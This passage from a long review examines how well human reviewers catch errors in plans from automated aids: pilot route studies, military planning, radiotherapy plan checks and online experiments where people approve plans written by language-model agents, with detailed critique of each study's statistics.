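The 1997 paper is more broadly about brittleness, the tendency of a planning aid to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. Smith and colleagues showed that how well this works depends on the aid's design, because its suggestion can influence the judgement of the person who is supposed to catch its faults. *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2017) still treated brittleness as a design problem, in energy and financial systems as well as aviation.

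### How much the numbers can bear

The detection rate measured on the Cheyenne flight is very imprecise. A result of four in ten pilots is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between one pilot and four. By the usual test for such small groups (Fisher's exact test), a gap at least that large would arise about 30% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The Portland flight's results are much firmer, since chance would produce such differences less than once in 200 times. They show that a computer's proposal changes what people choose, although nobody chose badly on that flight.

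The experiment also included only one poor proposal, so it doesn't show how pilots would react to a different kind of fault. The poor proposal came after two good ones, which may have made the pilots with the request and automatic versions more trusting. That is fairly realistic, because most planning aids are right most of the time. The setting was less realistic in that the pilots had known the software for about 90 minutes and no aircraft was actually heading into a storm.

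The error was easier to find than many in real plans. Pilots had the information they needed on the screens or from ordinary professional knowledge about thunderstorms, and didn't have to visit a site or discover that a record was out of date.

### A later test with military planners

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested whether the findings held for another planning aid. The aid, also called Weasel, lists the ways an enemy might position its forces, given the terrain and some assumptions. Eighteen members of the US armed forces each worked through three scenarios, and two evaluators scored the sets of enemy plans that the participants produced. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every plan in which the enemy covered all the approaches.

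Five participants repeated this omission when they had Weasel's help, and one made it without help. (The paper gives the first figure as three in one sentence and five in the rest.) Three of the five were among the study's five experts, who had at least six years' military experience, and the other two were among its 13 less experienced participants. The numbers are tiny, but they don't support the idea that expertise protects a reviewer from this kind of error.

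Average quality did not fall in that scenario, and across all three scenarios it rose when participants used Weasel, mainly among the less experienced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route. That seems plausible for an average score, but it is less reassuring if the enemy follows the plan missing from the list.

Hayes and colleagues say the 1997 flight-planning paper found that people were less likely to adopt a flawed solution if they explored the problem before seeing it. In their own study, four of the five participants who repeated the omission had written their own plans first. That is about what one would expect if the order made no difference, since two of the three procedures had participants plan first. Only one person made the omission unaided, so at least three of those four must have written a set of plans without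 this fault and then abandoned it after seeing Weasel's.

This complicates the advice to plan before looking at the computer's answer, which the pilot data also support only weakly. Pilots with the request version saw a computer route only when they asked for one, yet three in ten still chose the poor route, compared with four in ten of those who saw it at the start. Both groups differed more from the pilots who never saw a computer route than from each other.

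### What carries over to newer planning aids

The Testbed searched for the shortest route within fixed limits and treated forecasts as certain, so anyone who knew this could predict its fault. A newer program might allow for uncertain weather but fail in another way. A language model can also make many kinds of error in a single draft, and it usually supplies a fluent explanation, whereas the pilots saw a line on a map and some numbers. The 40% acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people would approve a bad plan from such a model. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it came from receiving a finished route and did not depend on how the software produced it.

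Explanations may help somewhat. In *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*, pilots had to evaluate automatically generated emergency plans quickly, and giving them the reasons for a plan improved some aspects of their reasoning about it. A reviewer who knew that the Testbed had assumed a perfect forecast would at least have known to question the forecast.

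Flyways, a more recent commercial aid, suggests changes while the dispatcher is planning a route, such as a small one that would save seven minutes. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of its suggestions during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Like the 96% for maintenance orders, that is an acceptance rate, so the share of errors that dispatchers caught is unknown.

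Layton and colleagues recommended that an aid show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also proposed that the software warn about routes that pass close to a developing storm, or not show them. They tested none of these changes. They cautioned that people may fixate on the computer's options and miss a better route, or fail to notice that one of the options is poor.

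## Physicists who check automated radiotherapy plans

Layton and colleagues could measure detection on only one faulty route, but radiotherapy researchers have planted many kinds of error in treatment plans and counted how many of the errors hospital physicists found. Two of these studies used software-generated plans. Most of the evidence here consists of measured detection rates, though the groups were small.

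### The plan, the margin and the check

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with radiation, and the plan sets out where the radiation should go. Planning starts from a CT scan. Someone outlines the target and the organs to protect, and a program calculates beams that will give the target the prescribed dose. The usual prescription in the prostate study described below was 60 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites an estimate of about 270 steps between the first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

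The prostate moves a little from day to day as the bladder and rectum fill, and staff cannot position a patient in exactly the same way each time. Planners therefore add a margin of a few millimetres on every side of the outlined target, and the program aims the dose at this larger shape, called the planning target volume (PTV). If the margin is too small, part of the target may lie outside the beam on some days, but if it is too large, the beam damages more of the rectum and bladder.

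To check a target margin, a reviewer has to know what the physician or the clinic intended, because the scan alone does not determine the correct margin. *Group consensus peer review in radiation oncology* lists target margins and prescription doses among the more subjective decisions physicians make.

A medical physicist checks the plan before treatment. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, count 135 items in the guidance for this check from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). For example, the physicist confirms that the planned dose matches the prescription, that the planner used the right scan, and that the beams meet at the intended point in the body (the isocentre). Most of these checks require the reviewer to compare the plan with another record. Physicians and the therapists who operate the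 machine also review the plan.

### How many errors physicists find in plans made by people

In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (2018), Gopan, Smith and colleagues planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts. They chose the errors from real incident reports, taking those that scored highest for frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a normal treatment. They had 113 chances to catch an error and caught it in 67% of them (95% confidence interval 58–75%).

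The average conceals large differences between types of error:

| Planted error | Share of reviews that found it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Isocentre wrong on the X-ray-like image used for positioning | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Isocentre wrong in the planning program | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The zero probably comes from only six reviews, judging by the width of the interval. It is still worrying, because every outline and dose calculation may be based on the wrong scan. Such a plan can be entirely consistent, so to catch the error, the physicist would have to look up which scan the planner should have used.

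In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues started with 4,407 incident reports from two clinics. They selected the 292 with the most potential for harm, added a small sample of minor ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each incident. The physicist's review could have detected 63%, and no other check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%.

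Ford and colleagues did not measure how many errors the checks caught, although other papers sometimes quote these figures as detection rates. A check that could reveal an error does so only if someone carries it out and notices the error. In Medical Xpress' *Combination of existing safety checks could greatly reduce radiotherapy errors* (2011), Ford says that a checklist was among the most effective measures, "assuming it's used consistently correctly, which it often isn't". The 97% figure is for the best combination of checks, which also included a device that images the radiation as it leaves the patient. Ford says that fewer than 1% of clinics were using this device, so almost no clinic had the full set of checks.

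Physicists seem to catch real errors less often. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of serious near misses at one institution. Of the 125 errors that went through a physicist's review and could have been detected there, the physicists caught 47, or 38%.

The gap between 38% and 67% has several possible explanations. Physicists who review mock charts know they are being studied. They also see errors far more often than at work, where they may check several plans before one has a significant problem, according to AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*. *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* reports that one clinic's staff caught 210 errors in about 5,000 second checks over two years, or about one in 24 checks. The 38% may also be too low, because physicists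 may correct some errors without reporting them. But errors that nobody noticed are also missing from the reports, and counting them would lower the rate.

Physicians may be no better than physicists at catching errors. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which physicians missed 45% of simulated errors at chart rounds, where they review one another's plans.

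Semeniuk and Wroe used software to recheck 159 plans that physicists had already approved, and it found at least one error in 37.1% of them, compared with 48.6% of 463 plans that had not yet reached a physicist. The rate was only about a quarter lower in the approved plans, and the real difference may be smaller because the software skipped one common type of error in them. However, the two groups contained different plans, and most of the errors were minor, such as scheduling a different type of positioning image from the one prescribed. The physicists did catch many severe errors, such as wrong doses, and may well have let small ones go or not counted them as errors.

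### A checklist for automated plans

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program that outlines the organs and produces a complete plan. It is intended for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people check the program's plans.

Eight physicists from MD Anderson, each with at least two years' experience, reviewed ten automated plans for cancers of the cervix, chest wall, and head and neck. Five of the ten contained planted errors, such as treatment on the wrong side of the body or a dose that missed part of the target. The physicists followed their normal process and found 27 of 40 errors. After a two-week break, they used a 90-item checklist to review ten different plans with similar errors and found 35 of 40.

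Most of the physicists complained that the checklist was too long and repeated what they already did. Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items specific to the software's output. They then tested the short version with 14 trainee physicists (residents), whom they randomly assigned to work with or without it.

| Reviewers and errors | Found without a checklist | Found with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
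| Physicists, all errors | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Physicists, dose scaled too high or too low | 25% | 75% |
| Physicists, dose does not cover the target as intended | 50% | 100% |
| Residents, all errors | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Residents, dose does not cover the target as intended | 0% | 17% |

The physicists always used the checklist second, after reviewing ten plans from the same software. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from practice, as Nealon and colleagues acknowledge. The residents' trial avoids this problem, but its result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Some residents also dropped out of the checklist group, leaving six, compared with eight in the other group. If those who dropped out were less diligent, the checklist would look more effective than it is.

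Both groups most often found the misplaced isocentre and the misplaced reference point, and detecting these errors depended least on experience. Nealon and colleagues credit the software's written report, which shows both clearly. The residents did poorly on target coverage, which takes clinical experience to judge in the lymph nodes. A reminder to look helped only one of the six residents who had the checklist.

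Nealon and colleagues say that physicists using the checklist detected a higher share of errors than those in earlier studies, and take this as a sign that the software's reports make errors evident. That is hard to support, because without a checklist their physicists found 68%, almost exactly the rate that Gopan and colleagues had measured on mock charts, and the planted errors differed from those in the earlier work. Neither study of the Assistant had physicists check human-made plans for comparison, so the results don't show whether automation makes physicists better or worse at checking.

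Nealon and colleagues also do not report specificity, so the checklist may have increased the number of false alarms as well as the number of errors found.

### A wrong margin in a plan that looks right

In the most recent study, *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) looked at errors that people make before the software starts work. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant that outlines and plans prostate treatments from start to finish. A staff member fills in a request form with the parts to treat, the prescribed dose and the margins. A user with a radiation oncologist's rights approves the form, and the program does the rest.

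The clinic's written directive called for 60 Gy to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm everywhere else. Court and colleagues made plans for 20 patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five. According to their table of entries, three of the five plans had a margin of 3 mm on all sides, one had a dose of 66 Gy, and one had both errors. The form limits each value to a permitted range, but all the wrong values were within it.

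Five physicists from MD Anderson, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all 20 plans in the hospital's usual planning program. They had the directive but not the request forms, and the researchers did not tell them which errors to look for.

Court and colleagues report that physicists caught 80% of wrong prescriptions, but the paper is inconsistent about how many there were. The table shows two, one in each batch of ten plans. According to the text, there was one in the first batch, which four of the five physicists found, and two in the second, where three physicists found both. With the table's two errors, the physicists made seven of ten possible detections, or 70%. With the text's three errors, the rate is 80% only if the other two physicists each found one of the two errors in the second batch. None of the physicists flagged a correct prescription.

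The physicists did much worse at checking the margins. Two never commented on the margins and so missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also flagged many of the 16 plans whose margins were correct.

| Physicist | Margin errors found | Correct margins flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% |
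| D and E | 0 of 4 each | None | 100% |

The letters are only labels, and the counts of false alarms follow from the specificities that Court and colleagues report. Physicist A found all four errors but flagged nine plans in each batch of ten. Flagging nine plans per batch at random would catch all four errors 64% of the time, so A's result is little evidence of skill. Physicist C also found all four but flagged only ten plans in total. Flagging that many at random would catch all four only about 4% of the time, so C's result is stronger evidence of skill, although six of the ten flags were wrong.

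### Why the wrong margin was hard to see

The software enlarged the target by 3 mm, as the form specified, and fitted the dose closely to the result. A physicist who opened the plan saw a smooth margin around the target and a dose that met every goal for the enlarged shape. In the median plan, 98% of the prostate's planning target volume (PTV) received at least 59.0 Gy, above the goal of 57 Gy. When Court and colleagues redrew the PTV with the margin from the directive, that figure fell to 56.2 Gy. The lymph nodes fell further short, at 41.8 Gy against a goal of 44.65 Gy.

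The usual tests of a plan's quality check whether the dose fits the target. They cannot reveal that someone has entered the wrong target, and better software makes the fit more convincing. The outdated seal on Pump A1 was similar because the draft matched every order the software had copied.

A wrong prescription is easier to find than a wrong margin because the physicist can compare two numbers, 66 and 60. The margin appears in the plan only as a distance between two surfaces. Two of the three physicists who checked it used an on-screen ruler, and the third enlarged the target again in the planning program and compared the shapes. Neither method worked well, because the surfaces curve in three dimensions and some of the structures are small. Different programs also enlarge the same shape slightly differently. Court and colleagues suggest that agreement to within 1 mm is reasonable to expect,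 but the correct and wrong margins differ by exactly 1 mm at the back of the prostate.

Court and colleagues tried two ways to help the physicists check margins. In the second batch, they ended the name of each planning target volume in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". This made no apparent difference, possibly because the physicists didn't expect to find such information in a name. Then they had the physicists review the first ten plans again, with a reference shape drawn 5 mm outside the target. Specificity did not improve. The reference may have been confusing because a correct prostate margin was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere, not 5 mm.

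Carelessness does not explain the missed errors well. The reviewers commented on poor outlines, unmet dose limits and an artificial hip that the plan had not allowed for. Three in five reviewers checked margins, which Court and colleagues say is in line with an AAPM survey of ordinary practice. Experience did not predict who would find the errors.

The study has only five reviewers, all from one hospital, and four margin errors. Court and colleagues argue that a larger study would be unlikely to change the conclusion. That is fair for the claim that clinics cannot rely on the physicist's review to catch wrong margins, but the percentages could easily be different elsewhere. A more important limit is that the physicists did not have the request form, which would have let them compare "3 mm" with the directive in seconds. Court and colleagues withheld it because they assume that busy reviewers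 may not look at it. They cite their own experience and published work on how rarely people read documentation. Similarly, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the residents in Nealon's study said they had gone through all the training material.

### When several checks are no better than one

If four independent checks each catch 60% of errors, each lets 40% through. The share of errors that gets past all four is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256, so together they catch about 97%. This is the main argument for keeping several mediocre checks instead of looking for one excellent one.

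Checks are independent if an error that gets past one is no more likely than other errors to get past the next. They are not independent when the request form gives the wrong margin, here 3 mm. The physician sees that the dose covers the planning target volume (PTV) drawn with that margin, and the physicist sees the same PTV. The therapists confirm that the machine has received the approved plan, and a radiation measurement confirms that the machine delivers it. None of these four checks tests whether the margin is right, so the plan can be approved even if all four are done perfectly.

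Even a small share of such errors greatly increases the number that reach patients. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 errors come from a wrong entry that no check verifies, and that each check catches two-thirds of the other 900. Each check still catches 60% overall, but the four checks together miss all 100 wrong entries and about 11 of the rest. As a result, 111 errors reach patients instead of the 26 that the simple calculation predicts. A fifth check of the same kind would catch about seven of the 111.

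Ford and colleagues found that using more than seven checks did not raise the share of errors caught above 97%. If the checks were independent, each extra one should catch some of the remaining errors, but none of the standard checks could have detected the last few per cent.

Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) show in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* how a clinic can estimate its detection rate from two successive checks without planting errors. At their clinic, the first check caught eight dose-calculation errors in 2,358 chart checks, and a repeat check during the first week of treatment caught two more. If both checks are equally likely to catch an error, each catches an estimated 75% (1 − 2/8) of the errors that reach it. That implies about 11 errors in all, including about one that both checks missed.

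The method also shows which items are worth checking again. By the same estimate, the clinic's physicists caught 84% of wrong beam energies and similar prescription errors in one check, and almost every wrong target dose. Kim and colleagues suggest that a clinic might stop rechecking the target dose, but they warn that other clinics should not assume these rates apply to them.

The calculation leaves out errors that neither check can reveal. If nine more charts had contained a wrong entry that both checks relied on, the clinic would still have recorded eight errors from the first check and two from the second, and the formula would still have given 75%. But the first check would have caught only 8 of 20 errors, or 40%.

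### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Court and the study's participants discussed and ranked measures that might work better, but did not test them. They ranked default values first, followed by alerts at entry, checklists and automated verification, with training and warnings in the user guide last.

**Default values** would fill in the clinic's usual margins so that staff rarely have to type them. This would lower the error rate of the drafts without changing the detection rate, which makes sense for an error that reviewers so often miss. The developers are adding defaults to the Assistant. Nobody has yet measured their effect on margins, but a similar change at Stanford provides some evidence. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* (Liu, Bush and colleagues, 2019) describes a script that generates the instructions for shifting the patient into position,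 which planners had previously prepared by hand. Reports of wrong shift instructions fell by 84.4%, but the hospital introduced a program for checking plans at the same time, which may explain part of the drop.

Defaults can also cause errors. A patient who needs an unusual margin will get the usual one if nobody remembers to change it, and a mistake in the default would affect every patient until someone noticed.

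**An alert at entry** would appear when someone changes a default, with a warning that later reviewers are unlikely to catch a mistake. The person filling in the form probably knows what the physician wants and can correct a slip immediately, whereas the physicist has to work out what the physician wanted days later from a shape in the plan. Court and colleagues cite studies from other areas of healthcare in which early warnings worked, but none that measured wrong margins. They also warn of alarm fatigue. In a clinic that often uses unusual margins, staff would see the alert so often that they would probably click past it.

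Nealon's two trials provide direct evidence for short checklists, with gains of 20 percentage points for physicists and 17 for residents, though practice and dropouts cast doubt on those figures. Reviewers said that the checklists did not lengthen the review. Adding "check the PTV margin" to a checklist would probably make physicists like D and E look, but A, B and C did look, and they raised 31 false alarms between them. In the third round of Court's study, one physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them after hearing about the problem, but specificity still did not improve. Having the physicist compare the number on the request form with the directive might work better, since it replaces a difficult measurement with an easy comparison.

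Automated verification has the most data. Liu's program compares the plan with the prescription and other records, and planners run it before a physician sees the plan. In the nine months after its introduction, reported planning errors fell from 16.1% of plans to 4.1%, and mismatches between plan and prescription fell by 82.7%. In a small side test, physicists found five errors in ten plans prepared without the program and one error in ten plans prepared with it. Their check took an average of 22 minutes without the program and 11 minutes with it.

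*Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Cleveland Clinic built an automated check into the step that produces the plan report, so planners could hardly avoid running it. The planning errors that therapists reported fell from 3.4% of plans to 1.5%, and the most dangerous ones fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. But the error rate more than doubled in 2017, from 0.8% to 1.9%, when the clinic replaced five of its six treatment machines and had to update the program's rules.

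Both studies compare one period with another and rely on staff to report errors voluntarily. If staff reported less in later years, the programs would look more effective than they were. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing each plan's first and last run through the program. Failed checks fell from 13.3% on the first run to 4.5% on the last. They concede that some planners may have left errors for the program to find instead of preparing the plan carefully, which would exaggerate the improvement.

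*Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a more mixed result at the University of Michigan. Treatment delays caused by planning errors fell from 121 in six months to 48, but physicists still found about four errors per day, compared with about five before. Covington and colleagues think that the program made errors easier to see, so physicists caught a larger share of them even though there were fewer to find. The fall in delays supports this. Mismatched prescriptions remained common at the physicist's check because staff typed in the prescription after the planner had run the program. Two delays happened because someone had not read the program's report.

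People prepared the plans in all of these hospitals, so we are inferring that the programs would do as well with automated plans. The programs also cover only part of the review. Gopan and colleagues estimated that software could have detected 29% of the serious near misses at their institution and 64% of those in an international database.

A program could measure a margin more accurately than a physicist with a ruler, and without fatigue, but it needs a correct value to compare against. If it takes that value from the request form, it will approve a 3 mm margin whenever the form lists 3 mm, even if the form is wrong. To catch that error, it has to take the value from the clinic's directive, but then it will also flag every patient for whom the physician deliberately chose a different margin. Someone who knows the physician's reasons still has to resolve those flags.

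## Online experiments on plans written by language models

The programs in the flight and radiotherapy studies searched for routes or calculated doses, whereas a language model writes its plan in ordinary sentences that almost anyone can read and edit. Many agents now respond to a request with a list of steps for the user to approve or edit. The agent then carries out the list, usually by turning each step into a call to another program, such as a bank's payment service.

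When users approve a plan before an agent carries it out, they can correct mistakes before any money moves. This works only if people notice the mistakes and agents then follow the approved plans. The evidence on whether people notice mistakes comes from three experiments, which measured how paid online participants, who were not planners at work, responded to flawed plans. The evidence on whether agents follow their plans comes mostly from software tests without reviewers.

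### Three flawed plans and three good ones

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people for *Plan-Then-Execute* through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant handled six everyday requests, in random order, with an AI agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and acted in a simulation, so no real money changed hands. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group could see the plan and the result but change neither, one could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions one at a time, and one could do both.

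Each plan consisted of main steps with details beneath them, and the tutorial explained that the agent turned each main step into exactly one action. For a request to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars, the plan put both transactions under one main step, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. In the credit card task, the user had given only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number. The plan for a television repair ended with a step to notify the user, for which the agent had no matching action, and in a sample run the agent booked the repair twice.

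All three plans read well. To notice the flaws, a participant had to compare the plan with the tutorial's rule or the list of available actions, much as a reviewer has to compare the seal for Pump A1 with the parts list.

After reading each plan, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to plans that covered the whole request and included every necessary detail. They counted trust as matching the plan if the participant said yes to a plan rated 5 or no to a plan rated lower. The ranges in the table run from the lowest group to the highest.

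| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trust matched the plan | Rating before editing | Rating after editing | Unedited plans that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | No step to find the card number | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% |
| Book a TV repair | A final step the agent cannot do | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% |
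| Set alarms | None | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% |
| Book flights | None | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% |

### Trusting nearly everything

On the flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of participants had trust that matched the plan's quality, compared with 75% to 97% on the good ones. A tendency to trust nearly every plan would explain this gap more simply than an ability to recognise good plans but not flawed ones. In the two groups that could not edit, everyone judged the same six plans. The reported percentages imply that these participants expressed distrust in about 48 of 381 answers on flawed plans and about 48 of 381 on good plans.

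That is a detection rate of about 13% and a specificity of about 87%. Someone who flagged 13% of the plans at random would have done just as well. Layton's pilots had about the same specificity, but they rejected the poor route 60% of the time.

He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the plans because they looked orderly and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". People who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less. Participants in a small pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the other three. But in the main study, people who could not edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones no more often than the good ones.

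A weakness of the scoring is that participants were asked about the outcome but scored on the plan. About three-quarters of the credit card runs ended correctly despite the missing step, so a participant who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome but was marked wrong. For the trip to Japan, the plan was perfect but the agent usually failed to carry it out properly, so a participant who trusted it was usually wrong about the outcome but was marked right.

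The currency task avoids this problem because no run with the unedited plan succeeded. Among participants who could not edit the plan, about 16% distrusted it. After the run, when the agent had already bought the euros and participants had seen what it did, about 46% distrusted the result.

### How editing damaged good plans

Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes raised the currency plan's average score only slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. Fixing the plan required splitting its main step in two, and the editing screen had a button for this. A successful split could raise the score from 2 to 5, so the small average gain is about what one would expect if roughly one participant in eight made the split and the rest changed nothing important. That estimate is consistent with the share of runs that ended correctly, which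 rose from zero to between 10% and 13%.

Editing made all three perfect plans worse. The alarm plan declined the most, from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group, and its share of correct runs fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. These figures slightly understate the decline because the researchers excluded four participants who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

He and colleagues do not report which edits did the harm, but deletions may have been a cause. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. Deleting a step also removed the details beneath it, and participants asked for an undo button, which the screen lacked. Someone who deleted a line that looked redundant may have removed a time or date that the agent needed. A maintenance planner could make the same mistake by cutting a work order step that seems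 too obvious to write down.

Editing made a statistically significant difference to the outcome in two tasks. It raised the share of correct runs by about 12 percentage points in the currency task, where the plan was faulty, and lowered it by about 14 points in the alarm task, where the plan was good. Whether users should edit plans therefore depends on how many plans are faulty. If these effects held for all faulty and good plans, letting users edit would increase the number of correct runs only if more than about half of all plans were faulty. A plant or a bank would not use software that produced so many faulty plans. However, this calculation gives every failure the same weight, and a missed currency trade could be much more serious than a missed alarm.

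Participants who edited also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plans. Neither their lower confidence nor experience with language models made their trust more accurate.

### Puzzles that a reader can check completely

People can do much better when the plan contains everything they need to check it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues gave 30 Prolific participants plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. A reader can check such a plan fully by tracking where the robot and the balls are after each step. Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always correct. Others came from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and the researchers arranged for half of these to be wrong.

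Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In He and colleagues' everyday tasks, participants who could not edit the plans did no better than guessing when their detection rate and specificity are averaged. Payment may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues paid a bonus for correct judgements, whereas He and colleagues paid one for good plans and correct results but not for accurate answers about trust. Before learning whether each plan was right, Chen and colleagues' participants rated their trust in GPT-4o at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the search program.

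Chen and colleagues also report that explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 88%. That finding is weak, because each explanation included whether the plan was correct, and participants read it before accepting or rejecting the plan. Participants without explanations had to decide before they learned the answer. Surprisingly, participants who had been given the answer still got 12% of decisions wrong, which suggests that some were not paying much attention.

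In another version, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Their accuracy was 69%, lower than without the rewriting, and their trust was somewhat higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan had been corrected and read it less critically. If that is right, letting users request changes could make them more willing to approve a plan that is no better than before. For example, a reviewer might approve the order for Pump A1 after the missing permit is added, even though four other errors remain.

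### Questions to answer before approving

A forcing prompt, known in research as a cognitive forcing function, is a question that the reviewer must answer before approving. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In earlier experiments, such prompts reduced over-reliance on single recommendations from software, but people found the most effective prompts frustrating. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing prompts on whole plans.

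Researchers gave 214 Prolific participants five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw a plan and a finished draft that followed it, both written in advance by GPT-4o. Three plans contained one seeded error each, and the researchers made sure the error carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had an unsound step, the plan for tidying up council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The plans for a library notice and a persuasive essay had no errors.

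Participants rated how ready the output was, answered the forcing prompt if their group had one, and rated the output again. They then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

With the assumptions prompt, participants chose a step in the plan and identified the assumptions behind it. They could select from a list or write their own. For Pump A1, a reviewer might choose the step that isolates the pump and answer that this step assumes the valve closes fully.

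Participants given the alternatives prompt had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth had no prompt and only clicked a button to proceed.

Participants accepted faulty outputs (over-reliance) least often with the assumptions prompt and most often with the alternatives prompt, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.008). No other pair of groups differed significantly, including the assumptions group and the group without a prompt.

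In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues write that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". "Reduced" suggests a comparison with no prompt, but the significant difference was between the assumptions prompt and the alternatives prompt. That difference could have arisen if the assumptions prompt helped a little and the alternatives prompt did some harm. A company deciding whether to add a prompt needs to know how it compares with no prompt. The study may have been too small to detect a difference between the two, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the group without a prompt.

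### An adjusted analysis that may be upside down

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that adjusts for differences among tasks and among participants. As reported, its result contradicts the abstract, because feedback was less accurate with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high (an odds ratio of 0.45). Estimated accuracy was 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt, and 58% with the alternatives prompt.

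There are good reasons to doubt that reading. In the unadjusted data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and the alternatives group the least, but the model reverses the order of all four groups. Participants were less accurate on tasks with seeded errors, but in the model they are more accurate. The accompanying text also describes the result as a reduction in mistakes.

The researchers may have coded the outcome in reverse, so that the statistical model predicts inaccurate feedback. In that case, accuracy would be about 67% in the assumptions group and 48% in the group without a prompt, which would support the abstract. But the paper reports two results for the comparison between these groups, one significant (*p* = 0.002) and one not (*p* = 0.33). Unless the researchers clarify it, the analysis does not establish whether the assumptions prompt is better or worse than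 no prompt.

The abstract's claim that users found the alternatives prompt more helpful is also doubtful. Participants' ratings of the two prompts did not differ significantly. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed a separate group of 12 people who had tried both, and six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the alternatives prompt. In the main experiment, the participants who answered both prompts gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but they did not accept significantly fewer faulty outputs than any other group.

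### What the prompts made people look at

The interviews show more clearly how a prompt might help. Before seeing any prompt, five of the 12 participants concentrated on the finished draft, four started with the plan, and three used the plan only for reference. Both prompts led people to check steps they had not examined, and often to return to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft and did not know how to begin checking it. After reading the prompt about assumptions, this person returned to one step and noticed that the model had relied on information missing from the source.

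Both prompts start from a step that is already in the plan, so they may be less useful for finding omissions. Suppose the order for Pump A1 again leaves out draining the casing. A reviewer who examines the step that opens the casing might realise that it assumes an empty casing and notice the omission, but one who examines a different step probably would not. The experiment cannot show how often reviewers find omissions this way, because each type of error appeared in only one task.

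Another weak point is that GPT-4o wrote the list of possible assumptions. A model that left draining the casing out of a plan might also leave "the casing is empty" out of the list. Reviewers could still write their own answer, but choosing one from the list is easier.

These participants could read the finished text and notice what was wrong with it. A work-order reviewer also has less to go on than they did, because the crew has not yet done the job.

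### From the approved plan to what the agent does

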